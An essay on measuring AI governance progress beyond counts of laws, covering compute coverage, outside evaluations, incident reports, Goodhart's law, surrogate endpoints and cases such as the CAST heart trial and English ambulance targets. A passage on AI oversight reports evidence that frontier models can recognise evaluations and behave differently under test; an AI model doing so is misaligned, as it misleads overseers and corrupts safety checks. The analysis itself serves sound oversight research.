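# Indicators for Tracking AI Risk Reduction Beyond Counting Policies

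## What policy counts record and what a closer indicator would record

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, public institutions and company rules that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. A growing part of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Governments and researchers mostly report progress as a policy count, which is a tally of the laws, strategies, commitments or institutions adopted, whatever their content or effect. Policy counts are easy to compile and compare across countries, but they do not show whether anyone builds dangerous systems more safely than before.

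Four other measures might track risk reduction more closely than policy counts do. The first is the share of the computing work behind frontier models that is subject to binding legal duties before release. The second is the extent to which outside bodies have examined those models on terms that others can confirm. The third is the number of reported AI incidents, and the fourth is ratings that score a company's or government's promises, written rules and actions separately. All four are proxies for risk reduction, which people cannot measure directly.

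### The tally of AI laws

The most widely used count of AI laws comes from the AI Index, an annual statistical report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). For the 2026 edition, its staff worked with Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a software agent searches a fixed set of legislative websites in the G20 countries, in each site's own language, for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm". Google's Gemini, a language model, screens every collected page and discards those below a relevance threshold. A second pass extracts each law's sectors, aims and legal status, and its bill number, which is used to remove duplicates. A final pass extracts the passages that justify the classification, and the Index's staff then check every inclusion by hand.

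The totals appear in the same report's policy chapter, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). The G20 countries had no AI laws on record in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025. Over the decade, the United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, and Italy 9; the chart's fourteen bars add up to 96. Each law is counted once, so an omnibus act with several AI provisions counts the same as a one-page bill, and the chapter states that volume is "not a measure of significance". Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the series, includes the same caution in its notes.

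The caution in the notes deserves more prominence. China has only one law in the chart, although the chapter's timeline shows Chinese regulators finalising mandatory labels for AI-generated content in March 2025. The tally probably misses those rules because it covers legislation and a regulator issued them. The European Union has no bar, even though its AI Act places duties on the developers of the largest models. Ranking governments by this chart would put Italy far ahead of China and leave out the EU.

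A count also combines policies that add requirements with policies that remove them. Stanford HAI searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for keywords and found 58 AI-related federal regulations from 2025. Its examples include an export-control rule that the administration withdrew four months after publication, and the executive order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which told agencies to suspend or rescind what they had done under an earlier order that included reporting requirements for advanced models. American states passed 150 AI laws in the same year. The chapter's list of prominent state actions includes Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits what government may do to restrict private computing, and a Texas act. Legislators removed most private-sector obligations from the Texas act before passing it, but it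 adds as much to the total as the stricter version would have.

Even a law that regulates developers may require little of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills with foreign rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such a law may stop a company from backsliding, which has some value. But a policy count rises when the law is signed, even if no developer has changed anything.

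Other counts have the same defect. Stanford HAI also tracks national AI strategies, and advises readers to treat them as signs of policy intent rather than actual progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). This is also a policy count, though METR also compares what the policies contain.

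### Grades and scorecards

Some early attempts to assess progress used judgement instead of counting. In *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance* (May 2023), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, gave letter grades to six ingredients he thought success in AI governance would require, with a reason for each.

| Ingredient | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of the stakes | B- | The public takes the risks seriously and supports regulation |
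| Technical tools for safety and oversight | C- | Too few people work on them, and much of the investment looks inefficient |
| Regulatory infrastructure | C+ | Policymakers have begun to pay serious attention |
| Public input and legitimate decisions | D+ | Relatively little effort so far, against a high bar |
| Societal resilience | F | Deepfakes and voice scams already circulate, and few policymakers grasp the scale of job displacement |
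| Steering development toward defensive uses | D+ | The market drives nearly everything good that happens |

These grades are hard to check because they are forecasts. Brundage imagined that AI matching or exceeding human ability would arrive within the decade, projected the current trend in each area forward, and graded how he expected the situation to look in retrospect. Another grader with other expectations could give quite different grades based on the same facts. The C+ for regulation also rests on attention from policymakers, which is an even earlier step than passing a law. Still, Brundage was judging whether the necessary things were falling into place fast enough, which a count of laws doesn't measure.

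*FLI Governance Scorecard and Framework*, also from 2023, assessed the content of AI proposals instead. Published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, it marked each proposal with ticks and crosses in twelve columns and used American regulators of drugs, aviation and nuclear power as a standard for comparison. The compromise text of the EU AI Act earned eight ticks, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut AI development down earned all twelve. It is easy to make a proposal strict when no legislature has adopted it, so content can be a poor guide to effect unless adoption is also considered.

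### From money spent to risk reduced

*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises most AI governance indices for measuring quantity. It borrows a framework from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who distinguishes between inputs and activities (resources deployed, rules adopted), the behaviour of the regulated parties, and outcomes, meaning changes in the underlying problem. He thinks the best indicators almost always measure the problem that the regulation was supposed to solve.

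AI policy is meant to reduce risk in several steps. Governments use money and staff to produce outputs such as laws and safety institutes. Developers then change how they train, test and release models, which lowers the risk of serious harm. Any of these steps can fail: a law may lack inspectors, a developer may comply only on paper, or a test that every developer runs may miss the danger. Even if risk falls, the law may not be the cause. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) reports Coglianese's warning that only careful research can pinpoint the effects of a particular regulatory procedure.

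Public spending belongs at the start of the chain, but the available figure does not measure spending on oversight. Stanford HAI finds $20.4 billion in American contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, a total that covers AI-related awards of any kind. Laws, strategies and institutes are outputs, and countries seem to have made the most progress on these. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national readiness, finds the most progress in institutions, with verification and compliance weaker and incident reporting behind. An outcome-proximal indicator measures something later in the chain, close to the harm itself. The four candidates come from separate texts and sit at different points in the chain.

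Of these indicators, coverage of training compute comes earliest in the chain. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. This amounts to a target of full coverage, though the paper does not express it as a statistic. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a statistic based on the number of models, forecasting between 6 and 35 releases within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with a median of 14 to 16. The coverage indicator combines the two ideas by measuring the share of all frontier models' training compute that went into models whose developers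 must meet an enforceable requirement before release or use.

Such a share gives a law weight according to how much it covers, so Montana's act would add nothing and the AI Act might add a good deal. But a covered developer may still ignore the rule. Compute is also an imperfect measure of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it is the most suitable first filter for oversight, because regulators can quantify it early and outsiders can verify it, but acknowledges that it is an imperfect proxy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy". The proxy may be getting worse because, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out, developers now gain capability from methods whose compute the usual accounting often leaves out.

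An indicator of outside access to models would record behaviour. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for "verified trust rather than declared trust", modelled on nuclear inspection, with regulators who employ staff able to evaluate a laboratory's internal safety work. For each legal provision on evaluation, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records who carries out the evaluation (the provider, an independent third party or a public authority) and whether that body is independent of the party being evaluated. An access indicator would record the same details for examinations that took place. It would not show what the examiners found or whether the developer acted on it.

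Incident reports lie furthest along the chain. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Brundage lists incident reporting among the parts of a working regulatory system, and *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* suggests two measures based on it, incidents per hour of user exposure and an index of harm weighted by severity. The raw number of reports supplies only the numerator of the first measure. It also depends on people noticing incidents and choosing to report them, so it can rise because harm has grown or because reporting has improved. A fall in frequent small harms also does not necessarily make a rare large one less likely.

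Tiered ratings can fall almost anywhere between counting policies and measuring risk reduction, depending on what the rater examines. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, giving 0 for silence, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score is 0.64, and when the risks are grouped into eight domains, only 2% of the document-domain pairs reach a 3. The scale distinguishes a pledge from an enforceable rule, but the essay acknowledges that even the top score reflects intent rather than efficacy. The Future of Life Institute's later index comes closer to measuring conduct, since it grades eight companies on areas such as risk assessment and current harms. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) reports that all eight received Ds and Fs on existential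 safety. Even with this kind of rating, a developer can act well on everything the rater inspects and still release a dangerous model.

### What ten quiet years would prove

Tracking AI risk reduction requires proxies because there is too little data to calculate a meaningful rate of AI catastrophes. Tracking catastrophes directly would be simpler, and aviation regulators can do something similar because there are enough flights to yield a meaningful fatality rate.

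Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability *p* in every year and that the years are independent. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The conventional 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual probability above about 26%, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. Ruling out an annual probability above 1% would take about 300 years without one. Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends approximating the limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients, when *n* is more than 30. Ten years is too few for this shortcut, which would give 30%.

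The 26% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds of this kind can cause problems when used in later predictions or decisions, and advise analysts to start from a prior that uses all the information they have. For AI, the result would depend mostly on the prior, which people disagree about a great deal.

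Evaluating a policy is harder still. If a new law halves the annual risk from 2% to 1%, the chance of a quiet decade rises from 82% to 90%. A quiet decade is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the law worked as if it did nothing, so observing one is very weak evidence that the law worked.

All this assumes a constant probability, which doesn't hold for fast-changing technology. If the risk varies, the record constrains only the combined chance of getting through all ten years. Nine years of no risk followed by one year at 90% would produce a quiet decade one time in ten, which is too often for the 95% test to reject that pattern. The eleventh year may also bring models unlike any the record covers.

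### Five tests for an indicator

Since the outcome is out of reach, the choice is among imperfect measures, and five tests help to compare them.

1. How close is the measure to the outcome? A count of laws has the whole of developer behaviour between it and lower risk.
2. Do the data exist? An indicator that depends on figures developers keep to themselves remains a proposal until somebody obliges them to publish.
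3. Can an outsider verify it? Someone with no tie to the government or company in question should be able to reach the same number from the same evidence.
4. How well does it resist gaming, that is, improvement in the indicator without improvement in what it stands for? Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target, applies to all of these candidates. A legislature that wanted a higher count of AI laws could split one bill into five.
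5. Does it respond to change? A useful number moves when practice gets better or worse, and soon enough for someone to act on it.

The count of laws does well on the second and third tests but badly on the other three. Statutes are public, and Digital Policy Alert's system keeps the passages behind each classification, so a sceptic can check the classifications. A record of catastrophes has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is the closest indicator to the outcome, and a large catastrophe would be hard to hide, but the record may stay at zero for decades while the risk doubles or halves.

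## Why a proxy fails once people are judged by it

Anyone who reads the statutes would notice if a legislature split one bill into five to raise its count of laws. Better proxies fail in ways that are harder to see, often soon after money, reputation or permission starts to depend on them. An economist and a psychologist both described this problem in the 1970s.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

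*Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, examined an approach to British monetary policy that the UK authorities had adopted in 1971 and had since found difficult to operate. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) restates Charles Goodhart's law in its original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

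The regularity behind Goodhart's law linked the money supply to national income. Central banks that wanted to control inflation targeted whichever measure of money had tracked income most steadily, and the link then broke down most severely for the measures they had chosen. This account comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog repost of a first-person encyclopedia entry, evidently by Goodhart himself. He calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later reworded it into the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

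The American psychologist Donald Campbell (2011), in a paper first published in 1976, argued more broadly that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He spoke of two laws because the number becomes less accurate and the activity it measures also gets worse.

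Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, shows how pressure to improve a measure can damage both the measure and the system it tracks. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could make it less accurate by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They could also make the justice system itself worse through bargains in which a burglar caught in the act earned a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher whom Campbell cites believed that many of these confessions were false.

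Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, but his comparison of votes and census figures in Chicago applies directly to new indicators. Elaborate precautions protected the vote and few protected the census, yet people trusted the census figures more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. An AI indicator that looks reliable while nobody acts on it may be like the Chicago census, so its record so far is little evidence of how reliable it would be once people are judged by it.

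### Four ways a measure and its goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail. In its setup, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but cannot observe it, so they act on a metric *M* instead, for example by accepting only cases in which *M* is above a cut-off.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If *M* equals *G* plus random error, then choosing the highest values of *M* also selects for lucky errors. Suppose true safety and the error in a safety rating both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A developer that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point safer than average. A government that excused the top-rated developer from inspection would partly reward luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, compares this to drafting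 basketball players by height alone. It treats regressional failure as the easiest of the four kinds of failure to correct, because a statistician can discount high scores by the right amount.

Extremal failure happens when the metric reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Incident reports could fail in the same way. Among AI companies that file some reports, fewer reports per user may well mean fewer harms. But a company that files none may have no way for staff or users to report anything, so the companies that know least about their own products could get the best score. *Embedded Agency* considers this kind of failure harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

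Causal failure happens when a measure tracks a goal only until people act to change the measure. Companies that published a frontier safety policy before any law required one may have been more careful than their competitors, because worry about the risks led them both to write the policy and to take precautions. A law requiring every developer to publish a policy would produce more policies without making developers more worried about the risks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies AI systems trained against an automated score, describes a similar case. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run longer, a system that learns to produce length will write longer answers that are no better.

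Adversarial failure requires another party with goals of its own. Sometimes that party exploits a metric for purposes the regulator overlooked. In other cases, the regulator's incentive creates the motive, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. If a government rewarded AI developers for the number of outside evaluations they underwent, a developer could commission a dozen short ones from firms that depend on its business.

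The four kinds of failure often occur together, but only the adversarial kind involves someone working against the regulator's purpose. A regulator who looks only for cheating would miss the rating that rewards luck, the reporting channel that receives no reports, and the useless policy document written in good faith.

### What medicine asks of a substitute measure

Medical researchers have an easier version of this problem, because they can eventually count the deaths. Trials that wait for deaths or strokes take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for using a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

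*Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives the main requirement as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*)

Here λ is the rate at which the true outcome occurs at time *t* among patients who have not yet had it, *S* is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and *Z* is the treatment group. Under this equation, the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so once a doctor knows how the surrogate has behaved, knowing whether the patient took the drug does not help predict the outcome.

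Correlation is a much weaker property. It requires only that *S* help predict the outcome, which is a separate condition on Prentice's list. A drug could lower blood pressure, which predicts strokes, and also damage the heart in some other way. Patients with identical blood pressure would then die at different rates depending on whether they took the drug. Doctors have been misled by proxies like this, most famously when they prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate.

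For AI policy, *Z* could be a new law, *S* an indicator and the outcome a serious harm. Prentice's condition would then require that developers with the same score be equally dangerous whether or not the law applies to them. The indicator would fail this condition if the law led companies to produce impressive paperwork, because a score of 8 would represent less safety after the law than before. It would also fail if a law protecting whistleblowers prevented harm in a way the score did not reflect, and the indicator would then make the law look less effective than it was.

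Few measures meet this standard even in medicine. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which examines eye measurements as signs of brain disease, calls it very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people designing trials, describes its criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that meeting the criteria would not prove causation, because they ignore common causes that influence both the proxy and the outcome.

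Nobody can apply the formula to AI catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to put into it. At most, researchers could test an indicator against frequent smaller harms such as fraud. But they can use the criterion to ask whether a policy could change either a proposed indicator or the danger without changing the other.

### Ten units of effort

A small model shows how easily an indicator can rise without a matching gain in safety. Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort. Each unit devoted to real safeguards adds 1 to safety and 1 to the indicator. Each unit devoted to appearance, such as polished documents or undemanding tests, adds 2 to the indicator and nothing to safety. The government sets a target of 12 for the indicator.

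| How the developer uses its effort | Indicator | Safety | Units left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on appearance | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 on appearance, 8 on safeguards | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 on safeguards | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A developer uses the fewest units to meet the target by doing no safety work, which leaves four units for building products. Meeting the target honestly would take 12 units, more than the developer has. So the safest developer in the table is the only one that misses the target.

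Now suppose inspectors check the claims and void each unit of appearance with probability *q*. The expected credit for a unit of appearance falls from 2 to 2(1 − *q*), while a unit of real safeguards still earns 1. Real safeguards therefore earn more credit only if *q* exceeds one half.

That rate is hard to reach, because *q* depends both on how often inspectors examine claims and on how often they recognise empty ones. If they examine 80% of claims and recognise 60% of the empty ones they examine, *q* is only 48%, and appearance still earns slightly more than real work. The required *q* also rises as appearance becomes easier to produce. If effort spent on appearance earns *k* times as much as the same effort spent on real work, *q* has to exceed 1 − 1/*k*, which is 75% when *k* is 4 and 90% when *k* is 10. A language model that drafts convincing safety documents in an afternoon would presumably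 raise *k*.

Penalties reduce the share of empty claims that inspectors need to catch. If the developer also loses *p* points for each voided unit, real safeguards score higher than empty claims once *q* exceeds 1/(2 + *p*). A penalty of 2 points lowers that threshold to 25%, and a penalty of 8 points lowers it to 10%. An inspectorate that can catch only a small share of empty claims may therefore still be effective if the penalty is large enough.

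All these thresholds assume that the reward rises steadily with the score. If the developer gains nothing for a score below 12 and loses nothing when inspectors void a claim, more checking does not make honesty the better choice, because ten units of honest work can never reach the target. The government would also have to lower the target to 10 or less.

The general theory behind this example is the multitask model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In their model, an employee has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest, so a weaker reward, or even a fixed salary, can be the better contract. A target can shift the developer's effort in the same way. Suppose the developer needs four units for its products and, without a target, would have put the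 other six into real safeguards. It can reach 12 only by spending all six on appearance, so the target reduces safety from 6 to 0.

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a statistician publishes a formula for scoring people and can anticipate how they will game it. People inflate their inputs until further inflation would cost more than it gains, and they inflate the most heavily weighted inputs most. If one input has a weight of 2 and the cost of inflating it by *a* is 2*a*², everyone inflates it by half a unit and gains one point. A statistician who knows the cost can subtract one point from everybody and recover accurate scores. The gaming continues, though, because anyone who stopped would fall a point behind. A regulator is unlikely to know what it costs an AI company to game its paperwork, and that cost is even less likely to be the same for every company, so the correction would be hard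 to apply.

### The measurement trap in AI oversight

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that these problems are unusually severe in AI oversight. It relies heavily on benchmarks, adversarial testing and other evaluations, and the companies being evaluated compete on the results. In most fields, a person has to study a test and work out how to beat it, which takes time and may fail. With AI, they claim, there is no such step, because benchmark results feed into what developers train their models to do.

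Gasser and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could deliberately do the same. They consider it a deeper problem that a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and they point to evidence that frontier models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated models actively manipulating a score as a future possibility, since the models in its experiments were too weak to do so.

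The other main evidence is contamination. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and Meta reported similar leaks for Llama 2. Although some later gains on such tests reflected real ability, others came from little more than familiarity with the questions.

This supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that every metric must decay under enough pressure. Contamination mostly affects tests of what models can do, and leaked questions are a different problem from a model that conceals its behaviour. The argument also applies unevenly to the four indicators. A model in training cannot change how much of the world's compute a law covers, so distortion of that figure would have to come from companies, lawyers and governments, and would probably be slower. An indicator of outside access is more exposed, because a model that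 recognises the examiners could make each examination less informative even if the count of examinations is accurate.

Gasser and colleagues recommend designing oversight on the assumption that its instruments will fail. They want separate measures for separate aspects of performance instead of a single score, regular independent reviews of whether each measure still tracks what it should, and sunset clauses that retire a benchmark unless somebody revalidates it. Warning signs would include a sudden run of near-perfect scores, or benchmark gains with no improvement in real use. Sunset clauses make progress harder to track over time, because replacing a measure breaks the series. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few years would help, though the old one might already be misleading by then.

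### Legal rules that rest on poor proxies

Legislators face the same difficulty when they define what a rule covers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy term or metric. The idea comes from AI safety research, where engineers distinguish what they want a system to do, what they specify, and what the system does. A legal rule likewise has a purpose, a text, and effects that depend on how courts interpret the text and how officials enforce it.

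The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park shows the two basic errors. If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is overinclusive, because it excludes vehicles that emit none. The ban is underinclusive if the purpose is to prevent loud music, because people can still carry in speakers.

One of the article's historical cases shows how adversarial failure creates such gaps. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were arguably never in orbit. A better-drafted ban followed only in 1979.

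An adversary played a smaller part in the failure of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in American homes and wrote detailed rules requiring royalties on digital recording equipment. It excluded computer hard drives from the definition of a digital musical recording. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a device that copied music only from a hard drive. The court recognised that this reading would largely defeat the Act.

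An indicator that measures how much activity a law covers depends on the law's definitions. If those definitions become outdated, as the ones in the Audio Home Recording Act did, the indicator could show full coverage of a kind of AI development that companies had mostly abandoned. The article examines compute thresholds and the term "frontier AI" as proxies with this weakness. Its remedies include using fewer proxy terms, reviewing and updating rules often, and stating a rule's purpose in its text. A stated purpose would also give whoever maintains an indicator something other than the proxy to check it against.

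### When an imperfect measure beats none

The same article acknowledges that a crude proxy is often the right choice. Drivers can follow "Speed Limit 55", and police can enforce it, much more consistently than "drive safely", even though driving above 55 miles per hour is sometimes safe and driving below it is sometimes dangerous. Campbell did not want to abandon indicators either. A commentary from the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, reads him as asking for protection against distortion, and criticises opponents of school testing who quote his law as though he wanted to abandon indicators.

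How far a noisy measure can be trusted depends partly on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the case in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting for high scores still helps, but by less than the scores suggest. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, making very large errors common enough, higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers. A few developers who could overstate their safety enormously would produce that pattern. A rating with such errors might still separate careless developers from moderately careful ones, but a government should not use it to pick the best.

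Whether a target does harm also depends on what would happen without it. In the ten-unit model, a developer with no interest in safety does no safety work with or without a target, so an unchecked target does not make it less safe. The target does harm if officials believe the 12 and cancel an inspection, or if it displaces work that a more conscientious developer would have done anyway. Where the alternative is to take companies at their word, even a weak measure may be an improvement, since a bare assurance takes less effort to produce than a polished document. An achievable target can do more if checks and penalties are strong enough to make real safeguards worthwhile for companies.

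Checks work best when the person checking has no stake in the score. In Texarkana, private contractors who earned more when pupils' test scores rose were teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test, and an outside evaluator discovered it. Campbell wanted institutions to make this kind of outside checking permanent. He also assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would help, though he noted that another scholar, Ridgway, doubted it.

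Using several indicators together makes gaming harder only if the same trick can't raise all of them. When Soviet planners judged factories by the value of their products, they got too much of a single item; when they used weight, they got too many of the heaviest items; and when they used number, they got too many of the easiest ones. A nail factory judged by weight made its largest nails, but it would have gained less from making only large ones if it had been judged by weight and number together. A polished safety document could raise a developer's rating and perhaps help it pass a superficial outside review, but it would not bring any more training compute under a binding law.

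## Trials and historical records of indicators that misled

The developer with ten units of effort is hypothetical, but real organisations have relied on misleading measures often enough that good records exist. A medical trial, studies of English health targets, an inquiry at the World Bank and a dispute over a pandemic index show how large the errors can be and who could have noticed them sooner.

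### Heart drugs that improved the wrong number

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, which stops the heart from pumping. Survivors with extra beats also died suddenly more often than those without them. Given this correlation and a plausible mechanism, doctors came to treat suppression of the beats as a sign that a drug was protecting the patient.

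The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study in 1982. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, the pilot compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients, partly to test whether any drug could safely suppress irregular heartbeats for a year. The pilot was too small to show an effect on deaths. If the five groups were equal, each had 100 patients, and a drug that raised the death rate from 3% to 8% would have caused about five extra deaths, which could easily have been chance.

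The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, recruited patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. Patients qualified for the comparison only if a drug suppressed their extra beats, and they were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had qualified. This design favored the drugs, because everyone in the comparison had already responded well on the proxy.

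*Preliminary report* (1989) gives results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so monitoring them would not have warned doctors of the higher death rate.

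The drugs failed Prentice's criterion badly, since the proxy improved while the death rate rose. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped that trial early too. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of arrhythmia, a difference that could be due to chance.

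CAST is about as strong as evidence against a proxy gets, but it covered a narrow group. All its patients had had a heart attack within the previous two years, and few had received the procedures that now restore blood flow to the heart. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that 19% had received angioplasty and another 19% bypass surgery. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to related drugs and to other kinds of heart disease, which *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls a major error of interpretation. Evidence that a proxy failed, like evidence that it worked, can mislead people who apply it to a different setting.

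### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

Unlike patients in the heart trial, who gained nothing from a good reading, managers of English ambulance services gained a great deal. From 2001, England published annual ratings of zero to three stars for each National Health Service organisation, or trust, based mostly on a few key targets. Newspapers named the trusts with no stars, and six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals got no stars in the first year lost their jobs. Ambulance trusts joined the system in 2002. Their hardest target was to reach 75% of category A calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes.

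Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, counted how many of England's 31 or 32 ambulance trusts met this standard each year, and how many met it for less urgent calls, which did not count toward the ratings.

| Year | Trusts reaching 75% of life-threatening calls in 8 minutes | Trusts reaching 75% of other emergency calls in 8 minutes |
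|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 1 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 1 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 1 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 1 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 1 |

Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without public rankings, and in each, ambulances reached fewer than 60% of such calls in time. When the Welsh service kept missing 75%, the government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%. Hospital waiting lists followed a similar pattern. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that by March 2003 virtually no English patient was waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

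Some of the reported improvement in England was false. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement plotted how many calls each trust had answered at each response time. In an accurate record, the number falls unevenly as response time increases, with no jump at eight minutes. In some trusts, it spiked just below eight minutes and then dropped. To test for this, the inspectors fitted a line to the calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number answered between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the record. They concluded that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. Another trust had a spike at every whole minute, but only because its staff rounded their entries, not because they were trying to meet the target.

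Bevan and Hamblin cite the inspectors' estimate that the most dramatic corrections improved performance by at most 6%, against gains of up to 20% since 1999. On that basis most of the improvement was real, but the estimate covers only altered times. Trusts also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A control room could improve its figures without leaving a spike by calling a borderline case life-threatening only when an ambulance was nearby. Staff at many trusts alleged this kind of manipulation, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

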